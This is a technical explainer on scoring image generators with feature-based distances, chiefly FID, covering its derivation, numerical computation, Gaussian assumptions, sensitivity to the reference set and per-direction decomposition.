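# Scoring Image Generators with Feature-Based Distances: FID, CLIP, DINOv2 and DreamSim

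## What it means to score an image generator by its features

An image generator is a program, almost always a neural network, that turns random numbers into pictures, usually guided by a class label or a written prompt. The picture changes with the random numbers, so the network has learned a distribution over images, in which some pictures are common, some are rare and most never appear. People who build generators want this distribution to match that of a collection of real images, and they need a number that measures how close the match is. The best known is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). To compute it, an evaluator passes many generated images and many real ones through a pretrained network and measures the distance between the two sets of outputs.

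A good match requires both quality and variety. A generator of animal pictures that returns the same flawless golden retriever for every input has quality but no variety, a failure researchers call mode collapse. Inspecting its pictures one at a time would not reveal this, so scoring has to use a whole set of images.

Nobody can write down the distribution of real photographs, and many generators give no access to the probability they assign to an image, so an evaluator can only compare samples from the generator with real photographs. Even when the probabilities are available, they are a poor guide to what the images look like. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) shows that a model can have a high likelihood even if almost all its samples are noise. If a generator uses a high-likelihood model 1% of the time and outputs white noise the other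 99%, the log-likelihood of real images drops by at most log 100, or about 4.61. The differences between competing models can be in the thousands, even on 32 by 32 images.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a generator that learns against a second network, which is trained to tell the generator's pictures from real ones. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it bit by bit. Sampling steps are the rounds of noise removal; fewer steps take less computation but usually give rougher images. Guidance is a sampling setting that pushes a diffusion model harder towards its label or prompt, usually reducing variety. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022) gets this effect by combining the model's estimates with and without the label. When *Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026) raised the guidance weight of the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion 1.4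 from 3.5 to 7.5, recall fell. Recall is the share of real images that fall among the generated ones. The training set is the images a generator learned from, and the validation set is a batch of real images from the same source that were kept out of training. Either can serve as the reference set, the real images against which an evaluator compares the generated ones.

### Why pixels will not do

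Comparing pictures pixel by pixel can make a blank image seem closer to the original than a slightly shifted copy. For example, a row of eight pixels with alternating black (0) and white (1) stripes is 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1. Shifting the stripes one pixel sideways gives 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0, which a viewer would call the same stripes. But every pixel now differs by 1, so the Euclidean distance between the rows (the square root of the summed squared differences) is √8, about 2.83. A plain grey row, 0.5 throughout, differs from the original by only 0.5 at each pixel, so its distance is √2, about 1.41, half that of the shifted stripes.

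Real photographs behave in much the same way. Theis and colleagues cropped a 28 by 28 window from each of the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs, and then slid the window diagonally one pixel at a time. The pictures looked almost the same, but in one example a shift of two pixels was enough to make a different photograph the nearest neighbour. Blurring causes the opposite error. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) point out in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* that people find blurring a large change, although the pixel distance is small.

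Features avoid much of this problem. A feature network (or encoder) is a pretrained network that turns an image into a list of numbers, called the image's features. A network that has learned to identify the object in a photograph must produce similar numbers for a dog and for the same dog shifted two pixels to the left, or its answer would change with every small shift.

Xu, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *An empirical study on evaluation metrics of generative adversarial networks*, tested the idea on whole sets of images by comparing 2,000 real pictures with 2,000 others, some of which they had shifted by up to 4 pixels or rotated by up to 15 degrees. By every score computed on pixels, the altered pictures appeared to come from a different distribution. The scores stayed almost constant when computed on the features of a ResNet-34, a network trained to classify the labelled photographs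 in ImageNet. The researchers then simulated mode collapse by sorting the training images into 50 clusters and replacing more and more clusters with their centres. They also computed the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one set of points must move to become the other. On pixels, this distance was smaller between the collapsed set and the real images than between two sets of real images. On features, every score got worse as the collapse spread.

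This is strong evidence for using features instead of pixels, but much weaker evidence about which features to use. Xu and colleagues report that two other networks, VGG and Inception, gave very similar results, but those were also trained on ImageNet, and the generated images in the study came from GANs whose output nobody would now mistake for photographs.

### Encode, summarise, compare

Every score of this family follows the same three steps.

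1. **Encode.** Pass each generated image and each reference image through the feature network. For FID the network is Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, and each image becomes 2,048 numbers, so 50,000 images become a table of about 100 million.
2. **Summarise.** Boil each table down to something comparable. FID keeps the average of each feature and the covariance of each pair, roughly 2.1 million distinct numbers in all. Other scores keep the individual points and work with the similarities between them, or with their positions along random lines.
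3. **Compare.** Compute one distance between the two summaries. FID uses the Fréchet distance, which grows as the averages and the covariances of the two sets drift apart.

A lower number means a closer match. Changing the network while keeping the other steps gives scores such as FD-CLIP and FD-DINOv2, and changing the second and third steps gives the kernel and sliced distances.

Information discarded in the first two steps cannot affect the score. If the network gives the same features to a hand with five fingers and a hand with six, the difference cannot change the score. Two sets of features with different distributions but the same mean and covariance have a Fréchet distance of zero. The pipeline also doesn't check for novelty, so a generator that stored its training images and reproduced them at random would score close to perfect against that training set.

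### Neighbouring scores that measure something else

These three steps give a score for a set of images, so a single image has no FID. Several other measures also use pretrained networks, and some share a name with one of the feature networks, so they are easy to confuse.

LPIPS, from Zhang and colleagues, is a distance between two images. They built and tested it with 484,000 human judgements, most of them from a task in which a person saw a small patch and two distorted versions of it and chose the version closer to the original. Deep features matched those choices better than the classic formulas did. Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023), in *DreamSim*, asked people the same kind of question about whole images that differ in things like pose, perspective or the number of objects, and built a distance from the answers. Researchers ask for choices because people are bad at giving consistent similarity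 ratings, as *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026) notes. Distances like LPIPS and DreamSim suit tasks where each output has a correct counterpart, such as sharpening a blurred photograph, but a newly invented picture has no counterpart to compare it with. DreamSim's network can also supply the features for comparing whole sets of images, which gives a score called FD-DreamSim, so a table column headed "DreamSim" could mean either the distance between two images or FD-DreamSim.

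Preference models score one image at a time, normally together with its prompt, and they learn from people's choices between generated pictures. PickScore was trained on *Pick-a-Pic* (2023), a dataset of choices by people who were making images for their own purposes, and ImageReward was trained on expert comparisons. Both are still in use, for example in *Disagreement-Aware Distribution Matching Distillation for Few-Step Diffusion Models* (2026), which reports them alongside a similar model, HPS v2. Unlike FID, they can pick the best picture out of a batch. In tests by *ImageReward* (2023) on real users' prompts, images that ImageReward had picked from batches of 64 beat those of plain Stable Diffusion 1.4 in 73% of human comparisons, and PickScore's picks won 72%. But an average of these scores doesn't measure variety, so a generator can answer "a dog" with the same well-liked retriever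 every time without lowering its average.

Text-image match scores measure whether a picture fits some words. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, used CLIP, a network that had learned from 400 million web images and their captions to give matching pictures and texts similar vectors. With v for the image's vector and c for the caption's,

CLIPScore(c, v) = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0).

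The cosine measures how nearly the two vectors point the same way. In practice it runs from about 0 to about 0.4, and the factor 2.5 stretches that range to roughly 0 to 1. Hessel and colleagues built the score to judge captions for a given picture, and people who evaluate text-to-image generators treat the prompt as the caption. The score can detect fairly small mismatches. When one noun in a correct caption was replaced with a wrong one ("bicycle" for "motorcycle"), the correct caption scored higher 87% of the time. FD-CLIP and CMMD also use CLIP, but they compare images with other images, not with text.

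### From the Inception Score to FID

The first widely used automatic score for generators had the encoding step and no reference set. Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs*, had been paying online workers to tell generated images from real ones, and found that the results shifted with the set-up of the task and the workers' motivation. As a substitute they ran every generated image through an Inception classifier and computed

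IS = exp( E_x [ KL( p(y|x) ‖ p(y) ) ] ).

Here p(y|x) is the list of 1,000 probabilities, one per ImageNet class, that the classifier assigns to image x, and p(y) is the average of those lists over all the generated images. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one list of probabilities departs from another, and E_x averages it over the images. The score is high when each picture gets a confident label and the labels differ from picture to picture. *A Note on the Inception Score* (Barratt and Sharma, 2018) rewrites the score's logarithm as H(y) − H(y|x), the uncertainty about the label across the whole set minus the average uncertainty for a single picture, so the score must lie between 1 and 1,000. A generator that always produces the same image scores 1, while one that produces only a single unmistakable picture for each class would score 1,000.

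Early evidence for the Inception Score was encouraging but limited. On CIFAR-10, *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* reports scores of 11.24 for real images, 8.09 for the best generator and 3.87 for a version without the component meant to prevent collapse. Crowd workers correctly sorted real from generated images 78.7% of the time, and 71.4% of the time when the generated images came from the top 1% by Inception Score. Salimans and colleagues could sort them with over 95% accuracy, so high-scoring images fooled hurried workers somewhat more often but were not necessarily hard to tell from real ones. They advised computing the score on 50,000 images and called it a "rough guide".

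The Inception Score's main defect is that its formula doesn't use real images. Barratt and Sharma give a one-dimensional example in which the data come in equal parts from two overlapping bell curves, centred at −1 and 1, and an ideal classifier estimates which curve each point came from. The generator with the best possible score puts half its points at minus infinity and half at plus infinity, where the classifier is certain. A uniform spread from −100 to 100 also scores higher than the true distribution. They also adjusted a GAN's images to raise the score, and reached about 900 when published scores were around 10, though the images looked no more natural than before. Xu and colleagues found the problem without adjusting any images. On bedroom photographs, the score improved as they replaced real images with a GAN's.

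*GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017) introduced FID to fix this. The paper is mainly about a way of training GANs, and it used FID to measure the results. FID drops the class labels and keeps Inception's features from the last pooling layer, just before classification. It then compares 50,000 generated images with statistics from the training set.

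"GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule Converge to a Local Nash ..." tested whether FID tracks visible damage by corrupting real images from CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, in six ways at increasing strength. The first five added Gaussian noise, blurred the faces, covered parts of them with black rectangles, twisted parts into a swirl, and turned scattered pixels black or white. The sixth replaced a growing share of the faces with ImageNet photographs. FID rose with the level of damage in every test, while the Inception Score fluctuated, stayed flat or moved the wrong way. The sixth test shows why, because ImageNet photographs add clear, varied objects from the classes the classifier was trained on, which raises the Inception Score.

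The comparison was somewhat unfair to the Inception Score, because ImageNet has no class for faces. The corruptions were also crude. A score that rises as black rectangles cover more of a face may still rank two good generators in the wrong order, because good generators differ in subtler ways. Passing such a test is a minimum requirement, but some newer scores fail it. *The Fault in Our Metrics* (2026) took 5,000 web images, added noise to a compressed version of each and decoded the result. Some scores count an image as realistic if it lies within a certain radius of a real image in feature space, where the radius is the distance from that real image to its k-th nearest neighbour. These scores still counted visibly damaged images as realistic, because the radius is very large in sparse regions of feature space.

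## Computing the Fréchet distance

Computing FID starts with two tables of Inception features, one for the reference set and one for the generated images. Each row is an image and each column is one of the 2,048 features. The formula uses only the mean and covariance of each table.

### From two tables to one number

Averaging each column of a set's feature matrix gives the set's mean, a list of 2,048 numbers written μ_r for the reference set and μ_g for the generated images.

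To compute the covariance, the evaluator subtracts each column's average from its entries. For each pair of columns, they multiply the two entries in every row, add up the products and divide by N − 1, where N is the number of images. The result is a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix, Σ_r or Σ_g. Its diagonal holds the variance of each feature, and the other entries measure how strongly two features rise and fall together. *On the Evaluation of Conditional GANs* (DeVries, Romero and colleagues, 2019) gives the formulas for the mean and covariance.

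The Fréchet distance is then

FD = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr( Σ_r + Σ_g − 2 (Σ_r^½ Σ_g Σ_r^½)^½ ).

The first term is the sum of the squared differences between the two lists of averages. Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The exponent ½ means a matrix square root, which is a matrix that gives the original when multiplied by itself, not the square root of each entry. The value that evaluators report as the Fréchet distance is the square of that distance.

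### The cost of moving one Gaussian onto another

A Gaussian in many dimensions is a bell-shaped cloud of points, and its mean and covariance describe it completely. The Fréchet distance is the smallest possible average squared distance that points in the reference cloud must move to form the generated cloud.

A plan pairs each starting point x with a destination y. Its average cost works out as

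E‖x − y‖² = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r) + Tr(Σ_g) − 2 Tr(Ψ),

where Ψ is the covariance between starting points and destinations. The two clouds fix the first three terms, so the plan can only affect the last one. The cheapest plan has the largest possible Tr(Ψ), which means that points far out in some direction should go to places far out in the same direction. There is a limit to this, because x and y together must have a covariance matrix that could actually occur, with no combination of features having a negative variance. Olkin and Pukelsheim (1982), in *The Distance between Two Random Vectors with Given Dispersion Matrices*, proved that the largest value of Tr(Ψ) is the trace of (Σ_r^½ Σ_g Σ_r^½)^½. Putting this into the cost gives the formula above. Dowson and Landau published the same result that year, and Olkin and Pukelsheim learned of it only when their own paper was in proof.

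In one dimension the largest possible covariance is the product of the two standard deviations, so the formula shrinks to

FD = (difference of means)² + (difference of standard deviations)².

Much the same is true in many dimensions. Alfonsi and Jourdain (2025), in *Quadratic Wasserstein distance between Gaussian laws revisited with correlation*, use the fact that one can always rotate the axes so that both Gaussians have the same correlations. The optimal transport plan then only shifts one Gaussian and stretches or squeezes it along each new axis. The trace term is the sum of the squared differences in standard deviation along these axes.

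For the first example, let the reference set have mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and the generated set mean 1 and standard deviation 1. The distance is (0 − 1)² + (2 − 1)² = 1 + 1 = 2. The plan with the smallest average squared move sends each reference point x to 1 + x/2, so a point at 2 stays where it is and a point at −2 moves to 0. That average is also 2. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (Lee and Kim, 2026) gives the corresponding plan for any number of dimensions and uses it to split the distance by direction.

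The second example has two features, each with mean 0 and variance 1 in both sets. The features are uncorrelated in the reference set and have a correlation of 0.8 in the generated set. Σ_r is then the identity matrix, so the product under the square root is just Σ_g, whose eigenvalues (the variances along its own natural axes) are 1.8 and 0.2. The distance is

2 + 2 − 2(√1.8 + √0.2) ≈ 4 − 3.58 ≈ 0.42.

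If you compared the two features one at a time, you would find no difference. Loosely speaking, a generator could draw beaches and umbrellas each as often as they occur in real photographs and still put umbrellas on beaches too rarely. The off-diagonal entries of the covariance matrices capture this kind of mistake.

### Taking the matrix square root

Heusel and colleagues wrote the last term of the formula as (Σ_r Σ_g)^½, without the symmetric arrangement. The two forms have the same trace because the two products have the same eigenvalues, and the trace of either square root is the sum of the square roots of those eigenvalues. The symmetric form is safer to compute. The plain product of two covariance matrices is usually not symmetric, and rounding can give it slightly negative or complex eigenvalues, so a general-purpose square-root routine may return imaginary numbers or fail. A symmetric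 matrix always has real eigenvalues, which standard software finds reliably.

A stable calculation goes like this:

1. Find the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of Σ_r, set any negative eigenvalues to zero, and build Σ_r^½ from the square roots of the rest.
2. Compute M = Σ_r^½ Σ_g Σ_r^½, and average M with its transpose to remove rounding errors.
3. Find the eigenvalues of M, set negative ones to zero, and add up their square roots.
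4. Add the squared distance between the means, the trace of Σ_r and the trace of Σ_g, and subtract twice the sum from step 3.

It is worth doing all this in 64-bit arithmetic, because square roots magnify small errors. An eigenvalue that should be 0 but comes out as 0.00000001 contributes 0.0001 to the sum. A thousand of them lower the score by 0.2, which is enough to swap two generators that are nearly tied. Small sets of images are the most exposed. Berthet, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MIND*, point out that the covariance matrix is rank-deficient when there are no more images than features. With 1,000 images, at least 1,049 of the 2,048 eigenvalues should be exactly zero. (Small sets also bias the score itself, even with perfect arithmetic.)

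Ready-made functions are available, such as PyTorch's *torchaudio.functional.frechet_distance*, which takes two means and two covariance matrices. A few checks catch most mistakes in any implementation. A set compared with itself should score 0, apart from rounding error. Swapping the two sets should not change the result, and a clearly negative score always means a numerical error.

The worked examples also make good tests, although each misses some errors. Code that takes the square root of each entry, instead of the matrix square root, passes the first example but returns 0 on the second instead of 0.42. Code that forgets to square the difference of means also passes the first example, because 1² = 1. Changing the means to 0 and 3 reveals this error, because the correct answer is then 10. Another common mistake is to pass in the table with its rows and columns swapped. NumPy's covariance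 function treats rows as variables by default, so a table with one image per row produces a 50,000 by 50,000 matrix, which takes 20 gigabytes of memory.

### Only means and covariances count

The third example compares a fair coin that gives −1 or +1 with a standard normal distribution. Both have mean 0 and variance 1, so the Fréchet distance is 0, even though the coin never gives a value near 0, where the normal distribution has most of its mass. The way to turn the normal distribution into the coin with the smallest mean squared change is to send every negative number to −1 and every positive number to +1. That mean squared change is 2 − 2√(2/π), or about 0.40.

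The formula underestimates the transport cost here, and it can never overestimate it. The derivation used only means and covariances, so no plan between any two distributions with those means and covariances can have a lower cost than the formula gives. *A Distributionally Robust Approach to Shannon Limits using the Wasserstein Distance* (2024) states this as an inequality, the Gelbrich bound, with equality when both distributions are Gaussian. Equality also holds for some other matched pairs, such as uniform distributions on two ellipsoids, according to *On Wasserstein distances for affine transformations of random vectors* (2023). So, sampling error aside, a large Fréchet distance proves that two sets of features differ, but sets with a small distance may still differ in ways that means and covariances don't capture.

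Two distributions are the same if the averages of all suitable functions of the data agree, and polynomials of every degree would suffice. Heusel and colleagues used only the first two degrees, which give the mean and covariance, "for practical reasons". They then assumed a Gaussian because it has the maximum entropy for a given mean and covariance, which roughly means that it adds the least extra structure. The score therefore doesn't measure features that only higher-degree polynomials would capture, including lopsidedness, heavy tails and separate clumps.

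*Rethinking FID* (Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated the problem in two dimensions. It compared a reference Gaussian, centred at the origin with variance σ² in each direction, with an equal mixture of four Gaussians placed to the right, left, top and bottom at a distance λ from the origin. Moving the four apart would increase the overall variance, so the researchers compensated by shrinking each component's variance to σ² − λ²/2 (the rule is in the supplementary material). With σ = 1, each component has variance 0.5 at λ = 1 but only 0.02 at λ = 1.4, where the mixture is four tight clumps around an empty middle.

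The mean and covariance of the mixture stayed the same, so the Fréchet distance was 0 at all seven stages of the experiment, as was a version that corrects for sample size. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance built from a similarity function between points, rose from 0 to 244.9.

### Inception features are not Gaussian

Like the coin and the four clumps, real features are not Gaussian. In *Evaluating generative networks using Gaussian mixtures of image features*, Luzi, Ortiz Marrero and colleagues (2021) tested each of the 2,048 Inception features on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. They used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the observed spread of values with a normal curve, and every feature failed at the 0.01 level. If even one feature is not normal, the set cannot be multivariate Gaussian. Features from three other ImageNet classifiers gave the same result.

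The networks' last pooling layer averages values that have already passed through a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so no feature can be negative and many values are close to zero. *TREND* (Lee and Lee, 2021) found that the distributions also have sharp peaks and long tails. Kurtosis, a measure of this, is 3 for a normal distribution. With zeros excluded, the Inception features had a median kurtosis of 8.5 and a mean of 28.6, and one feature reached 592.2.

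Jayasumana and colleagues tested all the features jointly for normality, using 30,000 photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with captions. They expected the features to form a cluster for each of the 1,000 classes Inception learned to recognize. Three tests rejected normality, with p-values near zero. In one of them, the result was 19,023 standard deviations from the value expected for a Gaussian.

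Tests on this many images will reject even a slight departure from a Gaussian, so the size of the departure matters more than the test result. We can calculate that size from the last figure. In a Gaussian with 2,048 dimensions, the squared distance from the centre, adjusted for the covariance, varies by only about 3% from point to point. For the COCO features it varies by about 39%, which is a large departure. Switching to CLIP does not solve the problem either, since its features failed the same tests.

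The formula gives a valid comparison of means and covariances whatever the shape of the features, but two sets of features can match on both and still differ in other ways. Chen (2026), in *What FID Hides*, proved that every distribution with any spread has a different one with the same mean and covariance. Chen then used real Inception features to build a batch that falls into two groups but has the mean and covariance of the real images. With 2,500 images in each set, this batch had an FID of 0.003, while real held-out photographs had an FID of 19.5.

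Using more images doesn't fix this problem. In a similar test on CIFAR-10, Chen drew samples from a two-group distribution with the same mean and covariance as the real photographs. The Fréchet distance barely separated the two: with 2,000 images, the samples scored 24.5 and real photographs scored 24.3, and with 25,000 images the scores were 2.00 and 1.99.

The gap can also change a ranking. Lee and Lee compared two hypothetical generators whose features had non-normal distributions, one of them visibly closer to the true distribution. The two FID scores were nearly equal, but the worse generator's was slightly better.

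All of these cases are artificial, however, and there is some evidence that ordinary generators cause fewer problems for FID. *Using Skew to Assess the Quality of GAN-Generated Image Features* (Luzi et al., 2024) extended FID to include skew, the lopsidedness of the features. In its ImageNet experiments, the new score either moved along with FID or, in some cases, agreed better with human perception. This is roughly what one would expect, because a generator that makes crude errors is unlikely to get millions of means and covariances right by accident.

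The Gaussian assumption probably matters little when one generator is far ahead of another. It matters more when scores are low and close together, because the mean and covariance then already match fairly well, and more of the remaining difference may lie in what the formula ignores. It matters most when someone has matched the mean and covariance on purpose.

### Why the number has no absolute scale

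A Fréchet distance of 0 has a clear meaning, but a distance of 10 can be interpreted only if one knows how it was computed. The distance is in squared feature units, and features have no natural unit. Multiplying every feature by 10 leaves the arrangement of the images unchanged but makes the score 100 times larger. The score also depends on the number of features, because the formula sums differences over all of them. If every feature's average differs by 0.05, the first term is 5.1 for a network with 2,048 features and 1.9 for one with 768. Berthet and colleagues encountered this problem when they designed a rival score, and multiplied it by three times the number of features to bring it into FID's range.

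With some networks, the score has a maximum. Jayasumana and colleagues rescale CLIP's features so that each image's feature vector has length 1. Two such vectors can be at most 2 apart, so the squared distance between them is at most 4, and the Fréchet distance cannot exceed 4 either. Inception features have no such limit, and Heusel and colleagues show early GAN faces with an FID of 500. The lowest FID among the sample faces in their paper is 3, but a distance of 3 on the rescaled CLIP features would be close to the worst possible.

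The scale of the distance changes with the dataset, even when the network stays the same. If the standard deviation of a generator's features is 10% too small in some direction, this adds (0.1σ)² to the distance, where σ is the reference set's standard deviation in that direction. The same 10% error therefore adds four times as much when σ is twice as large. Heusel and colleagues trained one GAN design on several datasets, and its best FID was 12.5 on celebrity faces, 36.9 on CIFAR-10 and 57.5 on bedrooms. These figures do not show that its bedrooms were more than four times as bad as its faces. *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* studied six datasets and found that widely dispersed ones can make FID worse while the individual images get better.

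Real photographs do not score 0 either. Luzi and colleagues measured an FID of 3.7 between the ImageNet validation images and the training set, so a generator with an FID of 3.7 under the same conditions would match real photographs on this measure. The figure will be different for other datasets, networks and numbers of images. Ratios between scores are also misleading, because FID is a squared distance. A generator with an FID of 4 is about 1.4 times as far from the reference set as one with an FID of 2, not twice as far.

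## Choosing the reference images and the generator's settings

The choice of reference set for a Fréchet distance determines what counts as good output. The score also depends on the generator's settings. Stable Diffusion 1.5 can score 8.4 or 14.9 against the same photographs, depending only on the guidance strength.

### The two usual protocols

Researchers usually test generators that take a class label on ImageNet. They generate 50,000 images across its 1,000 classes and compare them with the training set of about 1.28 million photographs. For generators that take a written prompt, the usual reference is COCO. In *Tortoise and Hare Guidance*, Lee, Pak and colleagues (2025) follow the common procedure of taking 30,000 captions from COCO's 2014 validation images, generating one picture per caption, and comparing the pictures with the photographs that the captions describe.

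On ImageNet, a generator scores well if it reproduces the training set's mix of classes and the typical look of its photographs, most of which came from Flickr. A striking picture doesn't improve the score if ImageNet has few pictures like it. This gives generators trained on ImageNet a large advantage. In *Setting-Matched and Semantics-Scaled Benchmarking of One-Step Generative Models* (2026), RAE, a diffusion model that takes ImageNet labels, had an FID of 2.61, while Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, a text-to-image model prompted with "a photo of a" and the class name, had an FID of 20.14. But Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large had a better CLIP score (32.10 against 30.31) and PickScore (22.04 against 20.43).

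The researchers then replaced the reference set with 25,252 images from the open web, which they had checked by hand against 757 of the ImageNet classes. RAE's FID rose to 10.79, while Stable Diffusion 3.5's barely changed, at 20.60. They take RAE's rise as a sign of overfitting to ImageNet. Overfitting probably explains part of the rise, but smaller sets also increase FID, and RAE's score was still about half of Stable Diffusion 3.5's.

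Evaluators also differ over which ImageNet images to use. This benchmark used the 50,000 validation images, and four of the five generators with published scores did worse than their developers had reported. The one-step generator iMF had an FID of 3.85 against a published 1.70, and the diffusion-style model SiT had 3.83 against 2.15. Only MeanFlow, another one-step generator, did better, with 10.00 against 11.40. The researchers attribute the gaps to differences in random seeds and hardware, and to the use of the training set as reference in some of the original papers, but they did not separate these causes. The gaps are larger than the differences between many leading models, so comparing two published scores is risky without checking that both used the same reference.

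On COCO, the captions serve only to give the generated and reference sets the same subjects. Shuffling the generated images among the captions would not change the FID, because a mean and a covariance do not depend on which image belongs to which prompt. A generator can therefore score well while getting its prompts wrong, as long as its images, taken together, resemble casual photographs of everyday scenes. For this reason, papers often report a CLIP score alongside FID.

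### More sampling steps, six reference sets

More sampling steps should give better pictures, because each step introduces a smaller numerical error. In *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, Yunghee Lee and Byeonghyun Pak tested whether FID also improves with more steps. They ran Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 15 to 50 steps, in increments of 5, and kept everything else fixed, including the guidance scale (7.5) and the starting noise for each prompt. They generated one image for each reference image.

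They did this for six reference sets. FFHQ and CelebA-HQ contain faces. COCO and Flickr30K contain everyday photographs with human-written captions. For ImageNet, the class names served as prompts. MJHQ-30K is an odd choice of reference because its 30,000 images are outputs of the generator Midjourney rather than photographs.

ImageReward generally rose with the number of steps on every set. FID fell on the two face sets, rose on COCO, Flickr30K and ImageNet, and hardly changed on MJHQ-30K. Someone who measured FID only on FFHQ would therefore conclude that extra steps improve this generator, the opposite of what COCO would show.

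The same thing happened when Lee and colleagues cut the steps on COCO from 50 to 20. FID improved from 14.13 to 13.37, while ImageReward dropped from 0.148 to 0.101. Neither change is large, but a method that speeds up a generator by skipping steps can lower FID while making the pictures slightly worse, so someone relying on FID could wrongly conclude that the speedup did not reduce quality.

Lee and Pak suspected that the shape of the reference set was responsible, and described each set with two numbers. The first is density, which is higher when the images are more tightly packed in feature space. For each image, they took minus the logarithm of the distance to its 80th nearest neighbour, then averaged over the set. CelebA-HQ's density of −2.36 corresponds to a typical distance of about 10.6, and Flickr30K's −2.80 to about 16.4.

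The second number, the effective rank, measures how many directions the features spread over. It starts from the singular values of the feature table, which give the amount of spread along each of the table's natural axes. Dividing them by their sum turns them into proportions p₁, p₂ and so on, and then

effective rank = exp( −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ ).

Two axes with equal spread give an effective rank of 2. If one axis has 90% of the total spread and the other 10%, the effective rank is about 1.4.

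| Reference set | Density | Effective rank | FID as steps increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA-HQ | −2.36 | 1,220 | falls |
| FFHQ | −2.48 | 1,243 | falls |
| COCO | −2.67 | 1,337 | rises |
| ImageNet | −2.68 | 1,431 | rises |
| MJHQ-30K | −2.74 | 1,341 | nearly flat |
| Flickr30K | −2.80 | 1,341 | rises |

They then fitted a line of FID against steps for each dataset and measured how well density and effective rank predict the slopes. Density explained 70.7% of the variation in slope between datasets, and effective rank explained 66.1%. The figures were 76.3% and 59.6% with KID, which applies MMD to Inception features, and 82.7% and 83.7% with FD-DINOv2, whose network learned from images without labels. So replacing Inception or the Fréchet formula does not remove the problem.

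The percentages are less reliable than they seem because they rest on six datasets and depend mostly on the contrast between faces and everything else. MJHQ-30K has the same effective rank as Flickr30K and a density between those of ImageNet and Flickr30K, yet its FID stayed nearly flat while theirs rose. Lee and Pak also note that they used a single generator, which may handle faces better or worse than open scenes, and that the effect of this difference could be confounded with the effect of the reference set's shape.

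ImageReward was also a substitute for human judges, and preference models have weaknesses too. According to *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026), Stable Diffusion 1.5 can outscore GPT-Image-2, a far newer model, if its prompt asks for an attractive face and the newer model's prompt asks for an unattractive one. Lee and Pak used the same prompts at every step count, so this bias would distort their face results only if extra steps also made the faces more attractive.

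Their theoretical argument goes only part of the way. They imagine reference features that vary with variance 1 in r out of D directions and not at all in the rest, and a generator that adds noise of variance λ² in every direction. The distance is then

FD = Dλ² + 2r(1 − √(1 + λ²)) ≈ (D − r)λ² for small λ.

With 2,048 features and λ = 0.1, the distance is about 8.5 when r is 1,200 and about 6.5 when r is 1,400, so the same flaw adds less to the distance when the reference is more spread out. But the distance in this model always falls when the noise falls, so, as Lee and Pak acknowledge, the model cannot produce an FID that rises as the pictures improve.

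### Splitting the distance by direction

Lee and Kim found a better explanation for the reversal by working out where in feature space the distance lies. Their method uses only the means and covariances that FID already needs:

1. Take the cheapest plan for moving the reference Gaussian onto the generated one. It sends each point x to T(x) = μ_g + A(x − μ_r), where A = Σ_r^−½ (Σ_r^½ Σ_g Σ_r^½)^½ Σ_r^−½.
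2. Write down each point's displacement, x − T(x), multiply it by its own transpose, and average over all points. The result is the displacement matrix, M = δδᵀ + (I − A) Σ_r (I − A), where δ = μ_r − μ_g and I is the identity matrix. The δδᵀ term comes from the gap between the means and the other term from the difference in spread.
3. For any direction w of length 1, compute wᵀMw. This is the average squared distance that points move along w.
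4. Add this up over a full set of perpendicular directions. The total is the trace of M, which equals the Fréchet distance, so each direction holds a definite share of the score.
5. Use the eigenvectors of M as the directions, in order of their eigenvalues. The first is the direction with the largest possible share.

In the earlier two-feature example, the features have a correlation of 0.8 in the generated set only, and the distance is 0.42. The first eigenvector is the direction in which one feature goes up while the other goes down, and it accounts for 0.31 of the 0.42, or 72%. The generated set has too little spread in that direction because its two features rarely move in opposite directions. The direction in which both go up together accounts for the other 28%.

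A direction's share of the distance can differ from the distance measured along that direction alone. The two sets have the same mean and variance along the first feature, so the distance along it alone is zero, but the formula still assigns it half of the 0.42 because points have to move along that axis to create the correlation.

Lee and Kim applied this to Stable Diffusion 1.5 at 50 steps, with COCO as the reference set, where the FID was 14.6. Of the 2,048 directions, the first accounted for 24.0% of the FID, the second for 3.8% and the third for 2.5%.

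Directions in Inception's feature space have no labels, so they used CLIP to describe them in words. They wrote opposing sets of prompts for 24 photographic concepts, such as a single clean subject against a cluttered scene. For each concept, they found the 10% of COCO photographs closest to each set and subtracted the average Inception features of one group from those of the other. Then they rebuilt each eigenvector from as few of these concept directions as possible. Simple composition contributed most to the first rebuilt eigenvector, which had a cosine similarity of 0.74 with the original. On average, the generator's pictures lay 0.69 standard deviations further towards the simple, single-subject end than COCO's photographs.

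The same direction accounts for most of the rise with steps. Lee and Kim kept the 50-step directions fixed, repeated the calculation at all eight step counts, and fitted a line to each direction's part of the FID against the total FID. The slopes add up to 1, so each gives that direction's share of the change in FID. The first direction's slope was 0.66. As the steps went from 15 to 50, the generator's average moved from 0.58 to 0.69 standard deviations towards simple compositions, away from COCO's clutter. The slopes of the first 440 directions added up to 1.62. The remaining 1,600 or so brought the sum back down to 1, because extra steps improved the match along them.

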